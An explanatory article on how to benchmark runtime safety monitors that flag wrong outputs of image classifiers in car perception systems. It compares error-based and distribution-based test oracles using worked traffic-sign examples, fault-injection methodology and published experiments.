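# Benchmarking safety monitors for machine-learning classifiers in automotive perception

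## What a safety monitor is and what a benchmark of one contains

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving rely on machine learning to interpret camera images. Classifiers do much of this work. A classifier is a model that assigns an image, or each pixel of an image, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as types of traffic sign. Engineers fit it to labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so nobody has a full specification of when it fails. A safety monitor is a component that checks the classifier while the vehicle is driving and raises an alarm when the vehicle should not rely on the classifier's output. The vehicle can then respond, for example by discarding the label, slowing down or handing control to the driver.

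Safety monitors go by many names. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), lists "safety kernel", "checker", "guardian agent" and "safety bag". Other papers use "supervisor" or "runtime monitor".

A monitor can miss a wrong label or raise an alarm over a correct one, and a benchmark measures how often each happens. It runs a fixed classifier and monitor on images whose true labels the testers know, then compares the monitor's alarms with those a perfect monitor would have raised. In their 2025 survey, Ferreira and colleagues found that evaluation methods differ from paper to paper and that experimental results conflict, so the field needs a common procedure.

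### A wrong label at 89% confidence

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a system that recognises Indian traffic signs on a small on-board computer. A detector finds candidate signs in the video, and a classifier sorts each one into one of 41 categories. In one frame, the detector picked out a large decorative roadside board, blue with text on it, and the classifier labelled it a direction sign with 89% confidence.

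The system had two safeguards of its own. If the classifier classified a small detection as an advertisement, the system changed the label to "unknown". The system also adopted a label only after it had appeared in at least three of the last five classified frames, with a mean confidence above 60%. Neither safeguard could stop the error, because the board was large and the confidence was high. The second would probably have prolonged it, because the system kept an adopted label until strong contrary evidence built up.

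A stricter confidence limit would not have helped much. The classifier also labelled two other unfamiliar boards as direction signs, at 50% and 52% confidence, and a limit of 60% would reject both. Rejecting the decorative board would take a limit of about 90%, which would also reject some correct labels, because in dense traffic the same classifier labelled real signs correctly at confidences between 80% and 95%.

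The confidence figure is a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is right. The network computes a raw score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Because the exponential function grows fast, a moderate lead in raw score produces high confidence. With 41 classes, a class whose score is 5.8 above each of the others receives 330/(330 + 40), or about 89%, since *e* to the power of 5.8 is about 330. The calculation does not measure whether the image resembles the training images. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) traces many high-confidence errors to this exponential, though its experiments also showed that wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones, so confidence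 carries some signal. *Towards safety monitoring of ML-based perception tasks of autonomous systems* nevertheless warns of wrong outputs at 99% confidence.

A monitor can use other evidence. For example, it could compare the values that the blue board produces inside the network with those that real direction signs produced during training, and raise an alarm if the two were far apart. The vehicle would then discard the label, and no false direction would reach the rest of the system. The board has the colour, shape and lettering of a real sign, so its internal values may look ordinary too, and it is unclear whether such a monitor would have caught it.

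Some misclassifications are more dangerous than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades confusions between signs by severity. On its scale, mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign poses no safety risk, whereas reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 may lead to a serious accident.

### Rules and training data

Engineers used safety monitors long before cars carried neural networks, and the traditional monitor checks a rule. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with a human. To enforce this, the engineer has the monitor compare the distance the robot needs to stop with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The same rule works for a car. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). A car travelling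 at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², needs 7 + 14 = 21 metres to stop. If the laser measures an obstacle at 18 metres, the monitor raises an alarm.

A rule-based monitor like this is short, and an engineer can verify it line by line. It works because the vehicle can measure every term in it. Image classification offers no such terms. Nobody can write a condition on pixel values that identifies a picture of a 30 km/h sign, and if somebody could, the car would not need the classifier. Rules about the inside of the network do not solve this problem. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that conditions on neuron values are opaque and give little information about the safety of the system.

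An emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but may need only to slow a little for a moving car. The laser signal does not distinguish the two, so a system that relied on the laser alone would have to stop for every obstacle. The car would then be safe in a narrow sense but of little use. Needless alarms reduce the system's availability, which is the engineering term for its readiness to carry out its task.

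For these reasons most monitors for classifiers are data-based: their developers fit them to training data, much as they fit the classifier itself. A simple one, from Dario and colleagues' work on detecting runways in images from landing aircraft, records the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges of the training images. It rejects any new image in the extreme tail of one of these four distributions. More elaborate monitors use the network's internal values or its outputs. Engineers can't verify any of these monitors line by line, as they can the braking rule. Reading the code doesn't tell them which wrong labels a monitor will catch, so they have to test it.

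Rule-based monitors are still useful alongside fitted ones for checking that a vehicle is within its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to operate. A speed limit or geographical boundary is easy to state as a rule and check with ordinary sensors.

### What a second sensor can check

Checking the classifier's output against another sensor works well for some tasks. The 2025 survey describes a monitor by Zhou and colleagues for a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. The monitor uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in many directions, to check whether the shapes in the labelled image agree with the measured points. Ramanagopal and colleagues used a second camera in a similar way. When an object detector found something in one of two nearly identical views but not the other, they treated the disagreement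 as a hint that the detector had missed an object.

Both methods depend on geometry. If the model labels an area as flat road and the lidar returns points a metre above the ground, one of them is wrong. A sign's meaning cannot be checked this way. Lidar would detect a flat rectangular panel beside the road whether it was the decorative board or a real direction sign. A 30 sign and an 80 sign are the same disc at the same height. Ferreira and colleagues therefore conclude that simple sensor signals are not enough to monitor purely semantic tasks such as classification. A second camera records the digits, but reading them takes another classifier, which may well make the same mistakes. A stored map of speed limits can help on some roads, but not with temporary signs at roadworks.

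### In-distribution data, out-of-distribution data and five threats

Data-based monitors depend on their training images, so much of the literature sorts test images by their relation to those images. In-distribution images are those a benchmark treats as coming from the same source as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution images are those it treats as different. No natural boundary separates the two, so each benchmark has to state its own rule. A common rule counts the test portion of the original dataset as in-distribution, and altered images and images from other sources as out-of-distribution.

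The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs also differs from the edge of the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images of runways against the approach angles and distances specified for their landing system, and 7,868 (64%) fell within those limits. The other 4,344 would be in-distribution for a classifier trained on the full set, even though the system was never meant to work in those conditions.

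*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) divides the inputs that can make a classifier fail into five kinds of threat. A new class is one the model has no label for, so if a dog crosses the road in front of a model with no class for dogs, every label it can give is wrong. A shift in conditions changes how members of the known classes look, as when fog or darkness sets in, or when a model trained on summer images is given pictures of pedestrians in winter coats. Noise is random variation in the pixel values, like the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. A sensor failure is a defect in the camera, which may leave pixels stuck at one value or displaced. An adversarial change is one somebody makes on purpose to cause an error, such as painting black lines on the road so that the model mistakes them for a lane.

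The same group's later survey, from 2025, categorizes threats differently. It groups noise, camera defects and bad weather together because they all change how the image looks but not what it shows. It also adds a category for errors on ordinary in-distribution images, such as misreading a clear sign, which even the best classifiers make. A threat is an input that *can* cause an error, so the classifier may still read a foggy sign correctly.

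### Fault injection and the FARM sets

The practice of deliberately causing problems to test a safeguard comes from hardware engineering. Fault-tolerant computers have mechanisms that detect faults and prevent harm from them, but faults occur too rarely for engineers to wait for them. In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) instead injected faults into working prototypes through the circuits' pins, using a tool called MESSALINE. They tried it on part of a computerised railway interlocking system, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, and on the communication system of Delta-4, a European research project.

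In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) describe a test using four sets, whose initials give their method its name, FARM. The faults (F) are what the testers inject. The activations (A) are the data that the system processes during the test, since a fault in an idle part of the system has no effect. The readouts (R) are the records of how the system behaved, and the measures (M) are the figures that the testers compute from the other three sets. Each experiment combines one fault, one activation and the resulting readout. Computing a measure takes a long series of experiments.

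The basic measure is the fraction *N*/*n*, where *n* is the number of experiments and *N* is the number in which the mechanism did its job within the observation period. The result depends on whether *n* includes experiments in which the injected fault had no effect. If testers inject 200 faults, 180 of them cause an error inside the system, and the mechanism detects 171 of those errors in time, then it has handled 171/200 = 85.5% of the injected faults, but 171/180 = 95% of those that had any effect. Arlat and colleagues call such a fraction "coverage", but in the literature on classifiers the word usually means the share of inputs whose predictions the system accepts.

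Arlat and colleagues also recommend statistically sampling both faults and activations from what the system will meet in operation. Otherwise the estimate is biased, however many experiments the testers run.

### The three modules of a monitor benchmark

In 2021, Ferreira and colleagues applied the FARM method to image classifiers and divided it into three modules: the data profile, the system under test and the evaluation. The data profile defines the normal images and threats in the test set and their proportions. The system under test consists of the classifier, the monitor and the response to an alarm, which the testers run together. The evaluation compares what the system did with what it should have done.

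| FARM set | In a hardware test | In a monitor benchmark | Module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | Faults injected at circuit pins | Threats, such as fog or a new class | Data profile |
| Activations | Data the computer processes during the test | The stream of images, normal ones included | Data profile |
| Readouts | Errors, error signals and their timing | True label, prediction, alarm, outcome, time and memory | System under test |
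| Measures | Share of faults handled, detection delay | Rates of correct and incorrect alarms, and running costs | Evaluation |

Faults and activations are separate in hardware, but here they share a module because, as Dario and colleagues note, disturbances at the level of the machine-learning model can enter only through the data. To inject fog, a tester has to change the image, which is also the input that activates the classifier.

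A single photograph can illustrate how the modules connect. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public dataset that Ferreira and colleagues used, contains many pictures of 30 km/h signs. For the data profile, the tester keeps one of these pictures unaltered and adds artificial fog to a copy at the middle of three strengths. The tester records "speed limit 30" as the true label of both pictures, along with the kind and strength of the threat in the foggy one.

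The foggy copy then enters the system under test. Suppose the classifier returns "speed limit 80" with a confidence of 89%. The monitor computes a score of 0.72 for the image, which is above its alarm threshold of 0.60, so it raises an alarm. The system discards the label, and the car keeps to the speed limit it already had. The test software saves all this as readouts, along with the 6 milliseconds and the memory that the monitor needed. The file also contains the true label, but the monitor can't access it, as it couldn't on the road.

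The evaluation uses an oracle, a rule that determines whether the monitor should raise an alarm on each test image. If the rule is that monitors should catch classifier errors, the monitor was right to raise an alarm on the foggy copy. A rule that requires an alarm on every out-of-distribution image gives the same result here. If the classifier had read the foggy sign correctly, the two rules would give different results, because only the second would require an alarm. That case corresponds to a hardware fault that never takes effect.

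### The four outcomes of an alarm decision

Each test image has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether the oracle requires one.

| | The oracle calls for rejection | The oracle calls for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True positive | False positive (false alarm) |
| **No alarm** | False negative (missed detection) | True negative |

The foggy copy is a true positive because the classifier mislabeled it and the monitor raised an alarm. If the monitor's score had been 0.50, the car would have received a limit of 80 on a road with a limit of 30, and the image would count as a false negative. If the classifier reads the normal copy correctly, that image is a true negative when the monitor lets the label through and a false positive when the monitor raises an alarm.

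"Positive" here means that the monitor raised an alarm, and "true" means that the oracle confirms its decision. This follows the 2025 survey, where a true positive is an invalid input that the monitor rejects and a true negative is a valid input that it accepts. Papers on object detection also use these terms for the detector. In the runway experiments of Dario and colleagues, a true positive of the detector is a predicted box that matches a real runway closely enough, whatever the monitor did.

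A missed detection leaves the vehicle with a wrong label, and the harm depends on which label it is. A false alarm can also cause harm, depending on how the system responds. If the system discards a correct reading of a sign, it loses some availability. Handing control to the driver is riskier when the situation demands a fast reaction, and Ferreira and colleagues caution that emergency braking may be unsafe for a car on a highway.

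## Deciding what counts as a correct alarm

Before testers can score a monitor, they have to decide which alarms are correct. They can require it to flag unusual (out-of-distribution) inputs, or to flag the classifier's errors on any input. An alarm for the foggy 30 sign that the classifier read as 80 would be correct under either definition. The choice matters when the classifier reads an unusual image correctly or misreads an ordinary one. Both happen often enough to change a monitor's score, and sometimes its rank.

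### The two oracles

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, wrote both rules as formulas. Let *f*(*x*) be the label that the classifier gives to image *x*, and Ω(*x*) the true label. Under the error-based oracle, the perfect monitor *m* is

*m*(*x*) = 0 if *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*), and 1 otherwise,

where 1 stands for an alarm. Guérin and colleagues call this task "out-of-model-scope detection", the model's scope being the set of images that it labels correctly. Under the distribution-based oracle, the perfect monitor is

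*m*(*x*) = 0 if *x* belongs to *D*, and 1 otherwise,

where *D* is the set of images that come from the same distribution as the training data.

The classifier *f* appears only in the first formula. If engineers retrain the classifier, it makes different mistakes, which changes the correct alarms under the error-based oracle but not under the distribution-based one. A tester using the distribution-based oracle can therefore mark a set of images once and reuse the marks with any classifier trained on the same data.

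A tester can use either oracle with different kinds of monitor. In their 2025 survey, Ferreira and colleagues point out that researchers use the same test images whichever oracle they choose, and that switching oracles changes only which images count as "should reject". Anyone who has the true labels and the classifier's predictions can compute both sets of results from one run.

### Eight cases and an exception

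In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues measured both how well a monitor detects out-of-distribution data, which they called its "specific" task, and how well it prevents wrong outputs, which they called its "overall" task. Each image is in or out of distribution, the monitor raises an alarm or doesn't, and the prediction is right or wrong, which makes eight cases.

| Image | Alarm | Prediction | Distribution-based oracle | Error-based oracle |
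|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Yes | Right | False positive | False positive |
| In-distribution | Yes | Wrong | False positive | True positive |
| In-distribution | No | Right | True negative | True negative |
| In-distribution | No | Wrong | True negative | False negative |
| Out-of-distribution | Yes | Right | True positive | False positive |
| Out-of-distribution | Yes | Wrong | True positive | True positive |
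| Out-of-distribution | No | Right | False negative | True negative |
| Out-of-distribution | No | Wrong | False negative | False negative |

The oracles disagree in the four rows where the classifier misreads an ordinary image or correctly reads an unusual one. The fourth row is the worst of these for safety. The classifier misreads a clear sign, the monitor raises no alarm, and the car receives the wrong speed limit, but the distribution-based oracle records a success.

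Ferreira and colleagues made one exception, for new classes. On an image of a new class, an alarm always counts as a true positive and no alarm always counts as a false negative, whatever the comparison of prediction and label shows. The error-based oracle doesn't need this exception in principle, because every prediction on a new class is an error. But if two datasets number their classes independently, the exception prevents software that compares only the numbers from counting a prediction of class 14 from one dataset as correct for an image of class 14 from the other.

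The exception can also hide correct predictions. One of the 2021 test sets used German traffic signs as in-distribution data and Belgian signs as new classes, but the two countries share many designs, including the stop sign. If a classifier trained on German signs labels a Belgian stop sign "stop", the label is correct, and a monitor that raises an alarm discards it. The exception counts that alarm as a true positive. Testers should therefore apply the exception class by class, after checking that the classifier has no matching class, and not to a whole foreign dataset.

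### An example with 10,000 images

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures of traffic signs. Of these, 8,000 are in-distribution, and the classifier misreads 240 of them (3%). The other 2,000 are shifted, for example by fog, and the classifier misreads 600 of them (30%). That makes 840 errors in all.

A monitor that detects shifted images perfectly would raise an alarm on all 2,000 of them and on nothing else, so it would score perfectly under the distribution-based oracle. Under the error-based oracle, it catches 600 of the 840 errors (71%) and misses the 240 on ordinary images. Only 30% of its alarms fall on errors, and the other 1,400 fall on correct predictions.

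A perfect error detector does just as badly when scored by the distribution-based oracle. It raises 840 alarms, of which 600 (71%) fall on shifted images, so it detects 30% of the 2,000 shifted images. The other 240 alarms count as false, although each of them stopped a wrong reading.

The vehicle accepts 8,000 labels with the shift detector, 240 of which are wrong, and 9,160 with the error detector, none of which are wrong.

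The 71% also depends on the share of shifted images in the test set. If only 200 of the 10,000 images were shifted and the error rates stayed the same, there would be 294 errors on ordinary images and 60 on shifted ones. The perfect shift detector would then catch 60 of 354 errors, or 17%. Improving the classifier on shifted images also lowers the share of errors caught, although the detector's score under the distribution-based oracle stays perfect. If engineers halved the errors on the original 2,000 shifted images, from 600 to 300, the same detector would catch 300 of 540 errors (56%), and 15% of its alarms would fall on errors.

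### The experiments of Guérin and colleagues

Guérin and colleagues tested whether such gaps appear with real classifiers. They used three public image datasets as in-distribution data: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs of objects and animals in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They combined the test portion of each with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three came from other datasets with no classes in common, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three were copies with adversarial changes. They used the resulting 27 test sets with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

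Guérin and colleagues first asked how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. No such detector exists, but testers can simulate its alarms because they know which images came from the out-of-distribution set. The researchers then scored these alarms against the classifiers' errors, using recall (the share of errors that are flagged) and precision (the share of alarms that flag an error).

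With new classes, precision was 1 in every scenario because every prediction on a new class is wrong. The median recall over the 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them a perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all on ordinary test images. Recall was even lower with altered and adversarial images, and precision also fell considerably because the classifiers labelled many of those images correctly.

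Recall on a test set with many new-class images probably overstates the share of errors the detector would catch in driving, because objects of an unknown class are surely a small minority of what the camera sees on most roads. If a test set has 10,000 ordinary images with an error rate of 8%, and 10,000 images of new classes, there are 10,800 errors. A detector that flags every new-class image but none of the 800 ordinary errors catches 93% of the total. With only 1,000 new-class images, it would catch 1,000 of 1,800, or 56%.

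The second experiment compared six existing monitors. Two use values from inside the network. The first measures the Mahalanobis distance between an image's internal values and those typical of each class, which adjusts for how the values vary together. The second, Outside-the-Box, records the ranges of these values during training and raises an alarm when a new image's values fall outside them. The other four use the network's outputs. One takes the highest softmax probability, and another, the energy score, combines the raw scores of all classes. The last two use the same two scores after ReAct, a step that clips unusually large internal values.

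Guérin and colleagues compared each pair of monitors over the 54 scenarios using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two monitors by size and checks whether one comes out ahead more consistently than chance would explain. They ran the comparisons once with each oracle and got different results. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for catching errors, but not for catching out-of-distribution images. ReAct's benefit was also clearest with the error-based oracle. A developer who chose a monitor by its out-of-distribution results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

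None of the images show road scenes, and the 54 scenarios share only three in-distribution datasets, so they are far from independent. The researchers also set the best possible alarm threshold for each monitor that needs one, which a developer could not know in advance. These limits affect the ranking more than they affect the simulation of the perfect detector, which involves no threshold or particular monitor.

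The choice of oracle also affects how developers should fit a monitor. Most use all the training images as examples of normal input. But the ResNet in these experiments misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which makes those images bad examples for a monitor meant to catch errors. Misclassified images also tend to be outliers, which stretch the ranges that Outside-the-Box records. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified images out, the monitor's mean recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding, though the statistical test found a slight decline.

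### Where the training distribution ends

The error-based oracle requires only labels and predictions, while the distribution-based one requires a boundary around *D*, which nobody can measure. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by gradually brightening the CIFAR-10 test images. Their ResNet classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. A tester has to decide at which factor the images leave the distribution. If the tester counts the images at factor 2 as outside it, a perfect detector will reject them all, and about four out of five of those alarms will discard a correct label. If the tester counts them as inside it, the same detector will let through all the errors on them, nearly a fifth of the images.

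Researchers also disagree about which inputs count as out-of-distribution. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work counts only new classes, while some also counts changes in appearance. The survey offers another definition, which covers inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This is closer to the error-based oracle, since whether a model can generalize to an image depends on the model. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects to treating altered images of known classes as out-of-distribution, because a classifier is supposed to work beyond its training data. The objection has some force for cars, since a manufacturer that has made its classifier robust to fog would not want a benchmark that rewards the monitor for rejecting every foggy image.

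### New classes, lucky guesses and unreadable signs

New classes are the only kind of threat for which the error-based and distribution-based oracles require the same response. The classifier has no right answer for an image of a new class, so both oracles call for an alarm every time. One reply from supporters of the distribution-based oracle is that a monitor therefore has to recognise new classes as new. This is true, but it gives no reason to let errors on ordinary images pass without an alarm.

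*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examined seven detectors and found that none could reject a large share of new-class images without also rejecting a large share of altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly. A distribution-based oracle that counts altered images as out-of-distribution hides this problem, because it treats alarms on those correctly labelled images as correct.

Another reply is that a correct label on a strange image may be luck, which a safe system should not rely on. The brightened images allow a rough check. Suppose the ResNet recognised a share *s* of the images at factor 2 and gave the rest labels unrelated to their content. With ten equally common classes, a tenth of those labels would be right by chance, so *s* + (1 − *s*)/10 = 0.804 and *s* = 0.78. Lucky guesses would then account for only about 2% of the images. At factor 4, the same calculation gives 31% recognised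 and 7% guessed correctly, so nearly one correct label in five would be luck. The argument therefore has some weight for badly degraded images but very little for mildly altered ones. With the 43 classes of the German traffic sign dataset, chance would contribute even less.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal values lack the meaningful features on which its output normally depends, even when the image looks ordinary and the output is confident. This would catch answers that are correct only by luck. (The paper calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope" as well, so the term now has two meanings.) The criterion is promising for a monitor but awkward as a test oracle, because a tester cannot tell from a labelled image whether the network's internal values contained the right features.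 The tester would need a second tool to look inside the network, and that tool's mistakes would affect the monitor's score.

The most convincing reply concerns ambiguous labels. A tester might add so much fog to a picture of a 30 sign that nobody can read the digits. The foggy image would still have the label "speed limit 30" from the original clear photograph. If the classifier outputs "30", the monitor should accept the prediction according to the error-based oracle, which seems wrong. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes in appearance make the classification task ill-posed, even though the set of classes stays the same, and that the system should then discard the prediction.

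Testers can handle altered images without defining the limits of the training distribution. They can show the images to several people and, where nobody can identify the sign, require an alarm regardless of the prediction, as Ferreira and colleagues do for new classes. Guérin and colleagues caution that images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network. That matters when human judgement is used to predict the network's errors, but here people would only decide whether the sign is still recognisable.

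Ambiguity is also common in ordinary data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked at images showing objects from more than one class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet images, as they should be. But the images come from the same source as the training data, so under the distribution-based oracle, the monitor should accept them all.

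### When unusual inputs are the right target

Rejecting every strange image as a precaution can discard many images that a detector would have handled correctly. Dario and colleagues compared their monitor, which uses only the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, with one that uses values from inside the runway detector, and scored both on the detector's errors. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 unaltered test images. Each monitor caught errors on about 4% of all the images, but the image-based monitor needlessly rejected 15.0% of all the images, compared with 6.6% for the internal one.

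The results changed when Dario and colleagues added noise. At the mildest of three noise levels, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of images. The image-based monitor caught all of these errors, but it rejected nearly every image, including 67.9% that it rejected needlessly. The internal monitor caught errors on only 3.9% of images and needlessly rejected 11.4%. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice. Their results support using both kinds of monitor in sequence, but they do not support a distribution-based oracle, since the error-based one already measured both the errors caught and the images needlessly rejected.

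The distribution-based oracle is the better choice when alarms help engineers keep the model and its safety case up to date. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes detectors that monitor incoming data for changes and prompt engineers to retrain the model or revise its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. An engineer collecting images for retraining would want to know that a car has met an unfamiliar type of sign, even if the classifier read it correctly. Such an alarm only saves an image, so the driver loses no functionality. The choice of oracle should depend on what the system does in response to an alarm. If an alarm discards the classifier's label, the benchmark should test whether the label was wrong.

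### Benchmarks of failure detection

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) independently reached the same view in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They observed that most work on out-of-distribution detection aims to catch a classifier's failures but instead tests whether a method can tell one dataset from another. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, scores methods from four research fields on how well they detect the classifier's errors, using ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes.

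No method beat the highest softmax probability across this range. This simple confidence figure gave the decorative roadside board 89%, so the result reflects the weakness of the other methods more than the strength of softmax. Methods from out-of-distribution research led mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training data. The main score was the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds. With a vision transformer on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, softmax had an average error rate of 6.9% and the Mahalanobis distance 8.3%. For a classifier of house numbers that also received CIFAR-10 photographs, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with 4.9% against 5.3% for softmax.

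When Jaeger and colleagues tested monitors on new classes, they took the unusual step of removing the classifier's errors on ordinary images from the test set. Counting these errors as images to accept would reward a monitor for missing them, and counting them as images to reject would mix error detection into a score meant to measure the detection of new classes. The errors on ordinary images then need a separate score, which FD-Shifts provides.

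Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) also found that no method consistently beat softmax by a significant margin. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026) summarized the literature similarly and added that distance-based scores are designed more to detect out-of-distribution inputs than errors. But Shin and Kim (2026) report progress in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They found that most detectors based on internal values measure how well the classes separate, which the softmax score already reflects. Their method, CANARY, measures how typical an image is for its predicted class in the part of the internal values that softmax ignores. Across five networks, it matched or improved error detection in 382 of 385 test conditions with shifted images. Shin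 and Kim chose all its settings using only in-distribution data.

Research that keeps to the distribution-based goal has shown that classifier-based monitors fit it poorly. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with a score of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on outside images helped with many new classes, but it cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. Pursuing the distribution-based goal this way can therefore create errors that the monitor then has to catch.

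Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 out-of-distribution detectors on 56 networks that shared an architecture but were trained differently. Detection improved as the networks' accuracy rose to about 76% and then declined slightly, so a more accurate classifier does not guarantee better detection. They also measured how well each detector separates out-of-distribution images from ordinary images that the network classified correctly, and then from those it misclassified. Any tester can run this check, and a detector that does well on the first comparison but badly on the second is probably responding to how hard an image is to classify rather than to its novelty.

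Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use an oracle that counts a rejection as correct if the image is out-of-distribution or the prediction is wrong. Their system has one score for unusual inputs and another for likely errors, and accepts a prediction only if it passes the threshold for each. Adding the score for unusual inputs to softmax confidence helped clearly when the out-of-distribution images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

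This combined rule is identical to the error-based oracle for new classes but much stricter for altered images of known classes. In the example with 10,000 images, it would require 2,240 alarms, one for each shifted image and one for each of the 240 errors on ordinary images. The perfect shift detector would have 89% recall and no false alarms, even though 1,400 of its alarms discard correct labels. A tester who adopts the combined rule should therefore restrict its out-of-distribution part to new classes and unreadable images, and judge foggy but legible signs by whether the classifier read them correctly.

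## Building the data profile from normal and altered images

A monitor's score depends on the test images in the data profile, because a monitor that catches most errors in fog may miss most of them at night. To build a data profile, testers write down where the vehicle is meant to drive, list the threats that could make the classifier fail there, and collect normal images. They then write a rule for producing each threat, decide how strong and how common each should be, keep the test images separate from the data that trained the system, and publish the counts.

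### Listing the conditions and threats

Testers first break the operational design domain into labels. For example, four kinds of weather, three kinds of light, four types of road and three states of wear on the signs give 144 combinations, and a real domain has many more. Covering every pair of labels, such as fog with a worn sign, requires fewer images because the example has 73 pairs and each image covers six of them.

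Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured this kind of coverage for a model that finds railway tracks in images. The test images covered 712 of 714 pairs (99.7%), but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When they added artificial fog, the overlap between the predicted and true areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. High coverage therefore means little if the list of labels is incomplete. It also doesn't show that the test set is balanced, because one image is enough to cover a pair.

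A hazard analysis helps find the missing labels. Sahu and Carlan describe CV-HAZOP, a computer vision method in which engineers combine each physical parameter with guide words such as "more". Combining "light source intensity" with "more" suggests overexposed objects, and "less" would suggest night or an unlit tunnel. Some threats come from a change in route rather than weather. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a car that must take a tunnel under a river because its usual bridge is closed.

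Testers should record whether each threat lies inside or outside the operational design domain. If the domain includes fog, the monitor should catch only the errors that the classifier still makes in fog. If the domain excludes snow, snowy images test whether the system detects that it has left its domain.

The list should also include harmless changes. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) point out that a monitor should not treat a change in the colour of surrounding traffic as a new situation. Testing the monitor on a few hundred recoloured images would show whether it makes this mistake.

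### Normal images and data splits

Normal images should come from the operational design domain, in roughly the mix the vehicle will meet, and testers should keep the ones the classifier gets wrong. Apart from the threat, the normal and threat images should differ as little as possible. In the night-time videos of Mishra and colleagues, signs cover an average of 5,499 pixels in the out-of-distribution video and 13,231 in another. A monitor could tell the two apart by sign size alone.

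A benchmark needs separate images for training the classifier, fitting the monitor, tuning the alarm threshold and running the final test. Dividing the images at random does not separate them properly. The training images in GTSRB, the German traffic sign dataset, come in series of about 30 that a car took while approaching one sign, so the 39,200 training images show only about 1,300 signs. If a tester sets aside a random 20% of them, almost every test image will have near-copies in the training set, which will make both the classifier and the monitor look better than they are.

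Testers can prevent these leaks by splitting the data by physical sign, drive or place before altering any image, so that each altered copy stays in the same portion as its original. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared dataset releases with ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, and found that many describe their data as "diverse" or "high quality" without documenting any controls against such leaks.

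### New classes

According to the 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues, testers usually make new-class test sets by merging two datasets that have no classes in common, or by splitting one dataset and training the classifier on only some of its classes. Merging is easy, but the two datasets usually also differ in camera, framing and image quality, and a monitor may respond to those differences instead of the new class. Splitting avoids this problem, but the classifier is then trained on fewer classes than the one in the vehicle.

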